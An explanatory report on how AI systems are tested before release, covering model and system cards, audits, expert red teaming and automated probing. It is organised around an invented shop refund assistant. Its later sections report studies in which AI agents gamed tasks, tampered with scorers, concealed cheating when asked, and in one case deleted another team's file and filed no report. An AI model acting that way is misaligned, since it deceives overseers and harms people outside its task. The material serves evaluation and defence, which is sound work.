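# Pre-deployment verification records for AI systems: what they contain and what standards they follow

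## What a verification record is

A pre-deployment verification record is the document or data file in which an organisation states what it tested in an AI system before release, what the tests found, what it changed as a result and what risk remains. Much of this matter reaches the public under other names, such as model card, system card or audit report. A complete record answers six questions:

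- Which system did the testers examine? The answer has to be exact enough for a reader to tell whether the product in front of them is the one in the record.
- Which tests did they run? A single deliberate test input or scenario is a probe. The record gives the number and kind of probes and the conditions of the run.
- What were the results, and who or what decided that a response counted as a failure? That judge, the grader, may be a person, a program or another AI model.
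- What did the developers change afterwards, and did they test again?
- Which risks remain after the tests and repairs? Standards call this residual risk.
- Who decided to release the system, and on what grounds?

Existing templates cover these questions unevenly. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), a draft standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes only one field of its basic model template compulsory. That field corresponds to the first question and must contain enough information to establish whether a given model is the one in the document. A more detailed version of the template recommends evaluation results, and any risk analysis in it should describe known residual risks. Its optional change log is for changes after deployment, so it leaves out the earlier repairs that a verification record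 needs.

A pre-deployment record is also limited in the kind of evidence it can hold. Tests before release imitate the use that developers expect, whereas an audit after release can examine what the system actually did. Diakopoulos (2026) draws this distinction in *Auditing AI Behavior*, a guide to AI audits.

### The refund assistant

In an invented example, an online shop wants an assistant that answers customers in writing and can issue refunds. The shop wrote the assistant's instructions, connected a language model to the order records and gave the model permission to issue refunds, but it did not train the model.

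The shop's staff test a first configuration, version A, before any customer sees it. They then revise the instructions and add a step that checks each refund before the payment goes out. The configuration with these two repairs is version B.

Both versions are tested on the same two sets of probes. One set contains 2,000 hostile attempts to get a refund that isn't due. For example, a customer might claim that a parcel never came when the courier has a signature for it, or type a message disguised as an order from the shop's manager. The other set contains 1,000 legitimate requests, which the assistant should handle properly.

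The test includes legitimate requests because an assistant that refused every refund would defeat all 2,000 hostile attempts but be useless to the shop. NIST (2025) took the same precaution in a pilot evaluation of chat applications. Its testers recorded a violation when an application either gave out prohibited content or withheld permitted content. In one task, they tried to make an application reveal the plot of a television series or withhold harmless information about other programmes.

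### The model and the system around it

Both repairs in the invented shop leave the model unchanged. Amironesei and Dunietz define an AI model narrowly, as the architecture and the parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They adopt an international definition of an AI system as the whole engineered product that generates content, forecasts, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. In the refund assistant, the system includes the instructions, the link to the order records, the permission to pay, the checking step and the settings. The system state is the full configuration at a given moment, so versions A and B are different system states that contain the same model.

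*Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the software company Red Hat, makes the common comparison of a model to an engine, which goes nowhere without a chassis, wheels and steering. A report on the engine is useful to a car buyer, but it doesn't cover the brakes.

The NIST draft nevertheless covers only the model. It leaves out even the filters that developers commonly ship with a model to screen its output, so a document that followed its model template would be the same for version A and version B. Amironesei and Dunietz explain that documentation of whole systems is less mature, that there is little literature to base a standard on, and that they found no principled way to include some surrounding components and exclude others. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, objected to leaving systems out. According to CADE's *The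 Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*, the group argued that many of the most significant risks come from the way components interact and pointed to several research frameworks for documenting systems.

For a verification record, the advocacy group has the stronger argument. The danger in the refund case comes from combining a persuadable model with permission to make payments, and neither alone is much of a threat to the shop's money. NIST's *Outline* (2025) for a separate standard on AI testing similarly warns that if an organisation sets out to assess a system's security but examines only the model, its findings do not reflect the system's security, because they omit areas such as infrastructure. But the drafting difficulty is also real, because there is no agreed list of what belongs to "the system". Whoever writes a record has to decide what the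 system includes and state that in the record.

### Verification, validation and evaluation

NIST's outline uses "evaluation" as the general term for finding out, by a documented method, whether or how far something meets a set of criteria. Verification and validation are evaluations with particular goals, and the outline takes both terms from ISO 9000, an international standard that defines quality management terms. Verification establishes whether what the developers built meets the requirements they were building to. Validation establishes whether it meets the requirements of a particular use, which requires knowing about the user and the setting.

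A system can pass verification and fail validation. Suppose the invented shop's specification contains a single rule, that the assistant may refund only orders less than thirty days old. If version B obeys the rule in every probe, it passes verification. But if many customers buy presents months ahead and the shop intends to accept those returns, version B fails validation because the rule doesn't match what the shop wants. More probes against the same rule would not reveal the mistake.

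Verification has a second sense in work on auditing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent scrutiny of the companies that build the most capable models, uses the word to mean confirming that a specific claim, commitment or property is true. Its example is a figure for the computing power used in training. This kind of verification requires a claim definite enough to check, but no specification. "Version B faced the same 2,000 hostile attempts as version A" is such a claim, although the shop's requirements don't mention it. A verification record involves both senses, because it reports whether the system met its requirements and consists of statements that somebody else could confirm or refute.

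Testing is narrower still in NIST's outline, where it means measuring defined characteristics by a specified, repeatable procedure. Running 3,000 fixed probes fits that definition, but having a specialist improvise attacks on the assistant for an afternoon fits poorly. Yet NIST's own pilot counted red teaming, in which people attack a system to make it fail, as one of its three levels of testing. The definitions are still unsettled. In *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft announced in August 2026, NIST asks the public how to define testing, evaluation, validation and verification. Anyone who writes "verified" in a record therefore has to specify what the system was verified against.

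### From model cards to audit reports

The model card is the oldest of the documents that now carry this evidence. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, proposed that every released model come with a record of one or two pages. They posted the paper in October 2018 and presented it the following January, so it is often dated 2019. Their concern was that people discovered failures only after models were in use, and they cite the example of Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. She and her colleagues went on to show that such systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women.

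The card Mitchell and colleagues designed has nine sections, running from the model's details and intended use, through the measures and data used to evaluate it, to ethical considerations and caveats. The developer writes the card and is meant to report performance separately for different groups of people and for combinations of groups, since a failure that affects only a few people may not show in an average. The card's intended readers range from engineers choosing a model to policymakers and people affected by the model's decisions. The card also records the model's version, which helps with verification because readers can match known bugs to the right version.

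*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found model cards for about 67% of the models on Hugging Face, a public model repository. The median card was about 238 words long, which leaves room for a description and a licence but hardly for an account of tests.

System cards came from the objection that a model seldom works alone. In February 2022, Meta argued that the same image classifier may serve one system that flags harmful content and another that recommends posts, and that a model card gives no full picture of either system (quoted in *AI System Disclosures* (2024) by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA)). Meta later published 22 system cards, written for general users, on the main AI systems behind Facebook and Instagram.

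The name has since changed. Sidhpurwala and colleagues describe how OpenAI and Anthropic issue a "system card" with a new model, covering the model's abilities, safety test results and outside evaluators' findings. Google publishes comparable material largely as model cards, and Microsoft as Transparency Notes. "Model report" is a convenient term for all of these. The developer writes them, and the title doesn't reliably show whether the subject is a model or a system.

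It is also unclear whom model cards serve. In comments to NTIA, Google DeepMind called them useful to developers, users and regulators, while researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, thought that long cards were failing users and affected people. NTIA's examples show that developers had wide discretion over what to disclose. Meta broke down the training data for its LLaMA model by source, but described the data for LLaMA 2 only as a new mix from public sources. Google published a card for PaLM 2, the model behind its Bard chatbot, but as of March 2024 had published none for Bard itself. NTIA observed that without a common form, readers have trouble telling whether a developer is concealing information or doesn't have it.

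Outside experts, rather than the company, write audit reports. In the process Brundage and colleagues describe, independent experts with access to non-public information check a company's claims and judge its practices against standards. Their report sets out its scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. Boards, executives and in some cases regulators read the full report, while the public gets a summary or a redacted version. Many writers consider independence central to an audit, and Diakopoulos suggests using "evaluation" or "assurance" instead when a product team examines its own work. Because an outside author doesn't guarantee a usable report, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, ask for context such as the auditors' expertise, access and funding. A company can also add this context to an existing model card or system card.

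The hypothetical shop would write its own verification record, since nobody else knows its configuration. The record's first reader is whoever must approve the release. For information about the underlying model, the shop relies on what the developer has published or an auditor has confirmed. Brundage and colleagues hold that an audit of a downstream company like this is fully credible only if somebody has also audited the underlying model. They also see a need to assess the particular deployment, because an audit of the model's developer does not cover how a system behaves in each setting where others use it.

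### "Automated behavioural attestation"

The term "verification record" has no settled definition. It joins two practices that writers usually describe separately. In automated behavioural testing, software generates or selects the probes, runs them and grades the responses. An attestation is a statement, signed by a person, an organisation or a hardware device, that something is true of a system or a test. A verification record can sensibly be read as an attestation of the results of automated behavioural testing, tied to an identified system. For the refund assistant, that would be a signed statement that version B, and no other configuration, was tested with the 3,000 probes and produced the stated results.

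Two papers from 2026 use "attestation" to mean different things. *Attestation is All You Need* uses "behavioral attestation" for a continuing check, after release, that an AI agent on a supercomputer keeps to its authorised task. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* uses "attestation" for confirming, just before an agent runs, that its model, tools and instructions match the approved ones. It does this by plain comparison, without any signature.

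*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) describes signed verification records, but they cover ordinary software rather than the conduct of an AI system. Before an AI agent may put new software into service, separate sources for automated tests, code review and a security scan must each supply a signed statement. Each statement is tied to one request and has an expiry date, so that nobody can reuse old evidence for a new release.

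*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) describes the testing half, which it calls certification. Software runs an agent through simulated tasks and computes its pass rate. An agent that scores 95% or more may be deployed, the software blocks one that scores below 80%, and an authorized person must decide on any agent in between.

A reader who sees the word "attested" in a record needs to find out which of these things happened. The invented shop's manager could use a check that the approved configuration is running to confirm that customers are reaching version B, but not to learn what version B does when a customer lies about a parcel.

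## Probing by human experts

In expert probing, skilled people search for failures by hand and adapt as they go. Developers usually call it manual red teaming. The name comes from military exercises in which a red team plays the enemy and a blue team defends. Computer security experts adopted it before AI developers did. For an AI product, the blue team is usually the engineers who built the system or will repair it.

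*Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025), a study based on interviews with practitioners, divides probing into four steps: suggesting risks, designing a strategy, attacking the system and proposing repairs. A verification record also needs to describe staffing, access and scoring, because these choices help determine what testers can find.

### The steps of an exercise

An exercise starts with choosing which harms to look for. In the invented shop, the managers choose refunds that aren't due and the disclosure of one customer's order to another. The university researchers whom Ren and colleagues interviewed tended to draw on their own expertise or published work at this stage. Company testers relied on hints from developers, talks with clients or a manager's checklist. One expert who tested a government chatbot had a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts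 to see whether the chatbot would produce them. Such a list makes the work easy to divide and count, but it doesn't help testers find harmful answers that contain none of the words.

The harms being tested for determine who should do the testing. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (Zhang, Suh and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes testers by pay, expertise and relationship to the organiser. Testers range from hired specialists, such as doctors and security analysts, through contractors and gig workers to unpaid members of the public, and a single exercise can mix them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, describes panels of experts and non-experts who probed for help with chemical and biological weapons. Non-experts matter there because one danger is that a model might supply the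 knowledge a novice lacks. The invented shop picks an investigator who handles disputed payments, a customer service worker and a programmer who helped build the assistant.

Testers then need access to the system in the right state. The shop gives its three testers all of version A, including its ability to issue refunds, but connects it to a copy of the order records so that no real money is paid out. Anthropic gave most of its participants web search, research tools and an earlier snapshot of Mythos 5.1 without the usual safeguards against harmful requests. Refusals would otherwise have hidden what the model could do. The testers therefore examined something other than the released product, so a record has to name the version tested.

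Outsiders get whatever access the developer allows. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, assessed Claude Mythos 5.2 before release using a programming interface and some information from Anthropic. A record needs more detail than a general promise of access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said outside researchers would get "employee level" access, but according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the pilot programme appears much more restrictive.

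Testers work without a script, trying something, reading the answer and following up whatever looks odd. Practitioners told Ren and colleagues that they used role play, stripped a request of its context or flooded a system with data. In the invented shop, the investigator gets a legitimate refund for a lost parcel and then complains that the money never arrived. The assistant apologises and pays again, a failure nobody had thought of when the exercise began.

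The testers log every attempt, including the failures, because otherwise a reader couldn't tell whether they tried a disguised order from the manager fifty times or never tried it. A useful entry contains the full exchange, the time, the system state and any action the assistant took. A language model can answer the same message differently each time, so the testers also repeat a successful attack and note how often it works.

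The next step is to judge how serious each finding is. Anthropic's experts used two scales. "Uplift" measures how much help a model gives, from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert). "Feasibility" measures whether a plan would work, from 0 (fundamental errors in several steps) to 3 (a motivated expert could carry it out without significant changes). Separate scales are useful because a model may give a specialist real help with a plan that still wouldn't work.

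The findings then go to people who can act on them. Some of the testers in the interview study also had to propose repairs, which is traditionally the blue team's job. With outside evaluators, it also matters who controls the text. METR discloses at the top of its summary of the Mythos 5.2 evaluation that it drafted the summary under an unpaid agreement, that Anthropic could review and edit it, and that METR approved the final version. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, OpenAI wants outside assessors to allow time for repairs before they publish. Such a delay is reasonable while an open flaw could harm users, but the record should still preserve the original finding and its date.

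After a repair, the testers repeat the attacks that worked. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company also reuses attacks across models. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, it tested the model against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals) from earlier rounds of testing. If an attack no longer works, that shows only that one route is closed. The invented shop therefore adds the double refund to its set of 2,000 hostile attempts, and the investigator also looks by hand for other ways to get version B to pay twice.

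### What experts contribute

Anthropic's card describes a recent exercise in which five biologists with doctorates, working with specialists in language models, had 16 hours to plan how crops could resist an imaginary engineered fungus. The task was defensive, but it tested the worrying possibility that generalists with a model could match scarce specialists. Two of the five teams included a plant disease specialist and scored slightly higher overall, but independent graders couldn't reliably tell specialist plans from generalist ones, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Seven of the nine participants thought the task impossible without the model.

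Anthropic concludes that the generalists largely overcame their lack of expertise. Five teams are too few to measure how much of the specialists' advantage remains, and no team in Anthropic's account worked without the model, so the evidence for how much it helped is partly the participants' own opinion. The specialists did show domain judgement when they noticed a trade-off between resistance genes acting on connected biological pathways, which the model had not mentioned.

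Reviewers on Anthropic's weapons panels also documented errors of scale by a factor of ten or more, and yield and dose figures that were guesses. Users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of these errors, while others carried them forward. A tester without the relevant knowledge might therefore record a confident but useless plan as a dangerous one.

People testing by hand can also find kinds of failure that nobody had listed. One tester told Ren and colleagues about a team that tested weather prediction software by getting into the underlying system and pausing the sensors that fed the AI. Querying the model alone would not have exposed that flaw, because it lay in the surrounding architecture.

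Experts can also judge what is plausible in use, but professional knowledge doesn't guarantee that they will judge it well. An engineer working on a psychological therapy assistant said that psychologists had advised on its design and that the assessment questionnaires were sound. Users were still often confused or dissatisfied when an AI sent them the questionnaires. One company in the study addressed this problem by including particularly aggressive users among its professional testers. The customer service worker in the invented shop is there for a similar reason, having read thousands of real complaints.

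### What limits them

The interview study is mainly about the organisations in which testers work. Ren and colleagues interviewed 17 people in China, including company testers, outsourced testers, engineers, a product manager and university researchers. They recruited participants through professional and social networks, then through referrals. More than half had less than a year's experience of red teaming. The sample can't show how common a problem is across the industry, but the interviewees described pressures that would not appear in a table of test results.

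Timing was one problem. Eleven participants described red teaming that began after the software was built, and four described testing just before public release. Serious findings at that stage lead to expensive changes and delays. On the fifth day of one exercise, a tester's boss hinted at letting the blue team win to avoid trouble later. In the weather project, managers at first thought the fabricated disaster reports might make good promotional material, but they later ordered the testers to stop.

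Red teams also tended to be small and junior. In one government project, six junior testers faced seventeen senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. Coverage was also uneven. Testers who knew how their colleagues had trained a model tended to look for bugs in that process and missed others. A manager told one outside expert to avoid attacks already documented online, assuming the engineers had fixed those weaknesses, so any that remained went untested.

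Results also depend on which experts take part. Two of Anthropic's chemistry experts rated Mythos 5.1 as comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third found it a very weak assistant and gave it 0 for uplift. The model's card plots each expert's rating separately, which shows the disagreement that an average would hide.

Skilled testers are expensive, and their work is tiring. Zhang and colleagues note that writing hostile prompts is repetitive and that exposure to harmful material can cause psychological distress. Most companies in the interview study offered no formal psychological support. At one of them, the job of checking AI-generated pornography gradually passed to women, whom managers considered less likely to quit.

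### Whether software should take over

These drawbacks are among the main arguments for automation. Software could run more tests for less money, spare people from disturbing material and apply one method to many systems. Zhang and colleagues accept these benefits but argue that automation should support human testers, not replace them. They want tools that build testers' skill, leave them in control of important decisions and let them adapt to a particular setting. For example, software could write variations on an expert's prompt, or alter a distressing image so that a tester can recognise the problem without seeing the image in full.

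Zhang and colleagues draw their main evidence from the history of content moderation. When social media companies automated the removal of harmful posts, their filters took down pictures of women breastfeeding and missed hate speech during the crisis in Myanmar. Wrongly flagged posts could also add to moderators' workload. The analogy gives good reason to keep people involved in judging context. It is weaker as evidence about finding failures, because a moderation filter has to be right about every post, whereas an automated attacker can be useful even if only one attempt in a thousand succeeds. Zhang and colleagues did not test any tools, so their essay can't show which method finds more failures.

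Eleven of the red teamers in the interview study had high hopes for automated tools but didn't rely on the existing ones, which participants called inaccurate or unsuited to their needs. One tester did use ChatGPT to rewrite scarce examples of convincing misinformation into many versions, but still chose the attack personally.

### What the record must state

To interpret the results of an exercise, readers need to know how the testers worked. The entries below are for the invented shop's exercise on version A.

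| The record states | Entry for the invented shop |
|---|---|
| Testers' expertise and independence | A payment fraud investigator, a customer service worker and a programmer; all are employees, and the programmer helped to build version A |
| Hours | 8 each, 24 in total, over two days |
| Access | All of version A, with permission to issue refunds, on a copy of the order records; no access to the model's parameters |
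| Instructions | Obtain a refund that isn't due, or another customer's order details, using only what a customer could type |
| Stopping rule | Stop after two days, whatever the results |
| All findings, with severity | High: pays twice for one parcel. High: obeys a message disguised as a manager's order. Low: gives a wrong return address |
| Areas not examined | Languages other than English; attacks that take more than two days |

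The record needs a separate entry on the testers' independence even when they come from outside, because *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports open questions about how independent such evaluators are. The rule for when testing stops also matters because it changes what the number of findings means. For example, the record will never show more than one serious finding if testers stop at the first, and a manager has influenced the result if testing continues until that manager is satisfied.

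Hours and access matter most when the testers find nothing serious. Suppose a skilled tester takes 40 hours on average to find a flaw, with the same chance of finding it in every hour. The probability of missing it in *t* hours is then e^(−*t*/40). A two-hour session would miss the flaw about 95% of the time, the invented shop's 24 hours about 55%, and 120 hours about 5%. The testers could report "no serious finding" after any of these sessions. Real testers tire and repeat themselves, so extra hours probably help less than the formula implies.

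Anthropic writes that it has "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1. This wording is suitably careful because it describes the result of a search and allows that less severe jailbreaks may exist. How reassuring the result is depends on who searched, for how long and with what access. More time can't make up for missing access: if the invented shop's testers had been given only the underlying model, with no power to issue refunds, they could have worked for a year without discovering that the assistant would refund the same parcel twice.

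## Automated behavioural testing and how it compares with expert probing

The invented shop's testers found the double refund in two days of improvised conversation. They can't say how often version A makes that mistake, or whether version B makes it less often, because no two of their conversations were alike. Automated behavioural testing can answer those questions by running many more conversations under fixed conditions. People still have to decide what counts as a failure and check that the grader applies their decision correctly.

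Governments have begun to publish advice on doing this well. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, published *Best Practice*, a guide for outside evaluators who run existing tests on language models.

### The stages of a test

A test starts with a definition of the behaviour. "Gives refunds too easily" is too vague to grade, so the invented shop writes that the assistant fails if it pays, or promises to pay, money that the order records and the returns policy don't support. The network wants evaluators to settle the definition before they run any tests and to say what it leaves out. It also warns that automation can lead evaluators to favour whatever a machine can score. The shop's test could end up covering wrongful payments, which software can easily count, and omitting rudeness to customers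 just because it is harder to score.

The shop's fraud investigator then writes 40 dishonest stories, including the double refund, and a language model turns each into 50 versions that differ in product, price, tone and spelling, for a total of 2,000 hostile probes. The probes have to suit the system being tested. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, give the example of a banking chatbot, which should be tested with probes about banking because a failure rate from unrelated ones could be misleading.

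Probes must also be labelled correctly. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) inspected a published set of 160 "harmful" prompts. They judged that answering one of the ten prompts about political activity would clearly break OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were plainly acceptable. A system that answered the two acceptable prompts would look unsafe even though it had behaved properly. The shop's set would contain the same error if a customer labelled "dishonest" were in fact owed the money.

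The software then runs the probes under a protocol, which the network defines as the full set of operating procedures, from choosing test items to scoring outputs. The guide recommends small trial runs first, to catch bugs before they waste money. Evaluators should record the model version, the settings and the company hosting the model, since a model can perform differently with different hosts. They should also run each item several times, because responses vary even at the setting meant to minimise randomness. The invented shop runs all its probes once on each version and repeats a random 100 of them ten times to see how much the answers change.

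Evaluators often adjust a protocol during testing, for example by rewording an instruction that the model misread. The network tells them to do this on different items from those used for the final result. Otherwise, they may settle on wording that happens to suit the items they report. The network calls using the same items for both one of the most common and consequential mistakes. The guide suggests two to five items for exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final evaluation, but adds that absolute numbers matter more than percentages.

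Some behaviours are easier to grade than others. In the shop, a program compares every payment with a list of refunds due, which requires no judgement. A language model checks the replies for promises of money, using written criteria. The network asks evaluators to weigh language-model graders, which may grade the same reply differently on different runs, against fixed rules.

A system that takes actions needs a grader that checks more than its final answer. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) recommends also judging the process, including whether the agent broke a constraint along the way. For example, the refund assistant might correctly refuse a claim but break a constraint by opening another customer's order to check it. A grader that saw only the refusal would pass the assistant.

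Testers need a log of an agent's actions because they cannot rely on the agent's own account. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five leading models cheated when the UK's AI Security Institute tested them on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked.

Efroni (2026) warns in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that human inspection and AI graders can both be unreliable at spotting cheating. Efroni's remedy is to build shortcuts into the tasks and have software detect when an agent takes one. The shop could similarly add an imaginary customer to its copy of the order records. If that customer's address appears in a reply, the assistant has disclosed private data. This method detects only the shortcuts that someone thought to plant.

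### Checking the grader against people

The network advises evaluators to compare an automated grader's results with human judgements on a representative sample, and describes this as one of the most important changes in procedure when software takes over grading. Evaluators may also use several graders and measure how often they agree. If software scans the transcripts for cheating or other odd behaviour, the network recommends that people also check a sample of its findings.

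When failures are rare, a grader with high overall accuracy can still overstate the failure rate. Suppose an assistant fails 20 of 2,000 probes, and the grader catches 90% of real failures but wrongly flags 2% of acceptable responses. It will flag about 58 responses, of which 18 are real failures and 40 are false alarms. The grader is right about nearly 98% of the responses, but the failure rate it reports is almost three times the true rate.

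A random sample of 100 responses would contain only about one real failure, which is too few to show how many the grader misses. The shop therefore has a person read every response the grader flags and a random 200 of those it passes. The flagged responses show the grader's false alarms, and the others give some idea of the failures it missed. Even 200 is a small sample for finding rare misses, so the record should state how many responses people read and how they chose them.

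For the last stage, the summary, the network advises evaluators to choose a statistic that fits their purpose, such as an average for typical performance or a worst case for risk, and to report its uncertainty. They should also keep the full logs of both the tested model and the grader, and read transcripts, especially of failed or strange runs. Transcripts could show that the shop's assistant failed 30 probes because it misread one date format, which an average would not reveal.

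The guide mostly covers tests of what models can do. It excludes adversarial testing, even automated forms such as refusal tests, and propensity tests, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. It also excludes tests of agents and refers readers elsewhere for them, although many of the same practices apply, according to the guide. The shop's 2,000 hostile probes fall under all three exclusions.

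Most of the guide's advice on logs and graders still applies, because a grader can misjudge a promise of money as easily as an exam answer. But the guide contains no advice on how hard the shop's imagined fraudster should try.

### Fixed sets, adaptive probes and auditing agents

A fixed test set is the easiest kind to repeat because every system gets the same probes. Once the probes become public, however, developers may train on them, deliberately or not, and a high score may then reflect familiarity. The network recommends keeping questions or answers private where possible. A set can also become so easy that it no longer distinguishes good systems from better ones.

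Adaptive testing uses the system's responses to choose what to try next. If the refund assistant gives an uncertain answer to a story about a damaged parcel but rejects every story about a lost one, the software writes more stories about damage. Srivastava and colleagues describe ASTRAL, a system that generates its own tests and uses a language model to judge the answers, and say that it brought out substantially more unsafe behaviour than fixed test sets did. Adaptive testing also makes systems harder to compare, because two assistants that respond differently will receive different tests, and a difference in their failure rates may partly reflect those tests.

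An AI agent can also audit another model over many turns. The evaluators give the agent an aim, such as obtaining a second refund for one parcel, and it plans its own approach. It might begin with an honest complaint, wait for the refund, then return with a new story that relies on details from the first conversation. Another model usually grades the transcript. This is the automated method closest to what the shop's investigator did by hand.

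An auditing agent may give up early or pursue a scenario that no customer would present. A clean result therefore depends on the auditor as well as the assistant, so the verification record needs to include the auditor's model version, instructions and turn limit.

### What a cheating rate measures

Gray Swan, an AI security company, published a large automated comparison in early December 2026. The company's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public website, covers 17 tests, including one for reward hacking, which means satisfying the checks on a task while defeating its purpose. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repetitions of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one case, an agent had to free up space in storage shared between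 teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate of the 20 models, at 0.8%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. A Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), gives rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

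Gray Swan defines the rate as the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the 25 scenarios. Faisal mistakenly calls 0.8% a share of scenarios, but even one scenario out of 25 would be 4%.

The average also doesn't show how the cheating is spread across scenarios. A model with a 60% rate might cheat in three out of five runs in every scenario, or it might cheat in every run of 15 scenarios and never in the other ten. A company that needed only those ten could face little risk from the second model. A buyer needs the results for each scenario to tell these models apart.

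The instructions given to an agent can greatly change how often it cheats. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. The strictest set, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but the added instructions made four models cheat more often.

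The thoroughness of the audit matters too. Under the ordinary instructions, Kouremetis found cheating in 37.1% of the runs that passed. Earlier audits found it in 0.3% of logs and 3.4% of successful runs. These figures have different bases, so they don't show exactly how much the earlier auditors missed, but a gap this large is a strong reason to ask how auditors looked for cheating before trusting a low rate.

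Testing AI agents alone may not reliably show how they will behave in a team. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied about 20,000 agents built on six leading models. Among agents that rarely cheated when working alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted.

Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes the stronger claim that minor cheating is a warning about settings where more is at stake. InternetUA mentions Anthropic research that gives this some support, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. But that research is evidence about how models learn, while Gray Swan's rate measures how often a model cheated in these scenarios. Using that rate to draw conclusions about how a model would behave in a hospital or a bank requires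 a further argument.

### Coverage, novelty, repeatability, cost and error

Software can run many more tests than people can. The shop's 3,000 probes would take one person 150 hours at three minutes a conversation, whereas its three testers spent 24 hours in total. But the 2,000 hostile probes are based on only 40 ideas, each written in 50 versions. If the investigator never thought of a customer who returns an empty box, none of these probes will show how the assistant handles that case. Srivastava and colleagues cite a study of red teaming on 100 generative AI products that reached a similar view, that automation widens coverage but human oversight remains indispensable.

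People are better placed to find new kinds of failure, because they can change what they count as a failure partway through a conversation. A fixed test could have recorded the double refund as a pass if its rules checked only whether the parcel was lost. Auditing agents are more flexible than fixed tests because they can change tactics, but they still need a grader that can detect an unexpected result. Automated testing also produces thousands of transcripts, in which a person may notice something that the grader had no rule for.

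Automated tests are easier to repeat than expert probing, particularly when they use a fixed set of test cases. A human tester who has already learned where version A is weak can't approach version B with the same lack of prior knowledge. Automated results are still not exactly reproducible. Srivastava and colleagues note that a success rate applies only to one session, and they suggest repeating the run to get a typical value.

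Expert probing costs roughly the same for each new version because somebody has to do it again. An automated test is expensive to set up, because someone has to write the stories, build the software and check the grader, but running it on the next version takes little extra work. A small shop that plans one release and never changes its assistant might reasonably spend the money on more hours with the investigator instead. Few shops are in that position, since the underlying model may change even when the shop does nothing.

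The two approaches also make different grading mistakes. Experts can explain their verdicts and consider the context, but they sometimes disagree, as the chemistry specialists on Anthropic's panel did. An automated grader repeats the same mistake. If it treats "I'll look into your refund" as a promise to pay, it will do so in every conversation where the phrase occurs, and running more probes won't reduce the error. However, people can measure such a mistake on a sample and correct for it, which is hard to do with one tester's judgement from a single session.

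### An experiment on the same targets

Direct comparisons are scarce. Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, analysed 400 days of activity, ending in March 2025, on Crucible, a practice site where users try to make protected language models reveal a secret or break some other rule. The site belongs to Dreadnode, the security company that also published Kouremetis's work. The data cover 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges. Users could type into a chat window or write a program to send messages, so manual and automated attempts had the same targets. The site confirmed each solution, so grading errors do not affect the success rates.

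Mulla and colleagues counted a success when a user eventually solved a given challenge. Users succeeded in 47.6% of cases when they worked only by hand and in 69.5% when they used any automation. The automated group comprised 347 user-challenge pairs, and in more than half of them the user had also worked by hand.

Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts, compared with 8.0 for manual sessions. That is about 59 times as many attempts per session, for a success rate about one and a half times as high. The extra attempts may still be worthwhile, since a program can make them with little effort, but the typical handwritten attempt seems to have been far more effective than the typical automated one.

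The experiment also can't isolate the effect of automation, because users chose their own method. Those able to write an attack program may have been more skilled, which would inflate the automated rate. Mulla and colleagues also point out that users have little reason to automate a challenge they can solve by hand in five minutes, so automation is concentrated on the harder ones. A better design would randomly assign each tester to one method and give all testers equal time.

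Sorting the sessions introduced further error. Mulla and colleagues used rules, a trained classifier and two language models to decide which sessions were automated. One language model identified 580 automated sessions and the other 881. The researchers accept that they probably labelled some manual sessions as automated.

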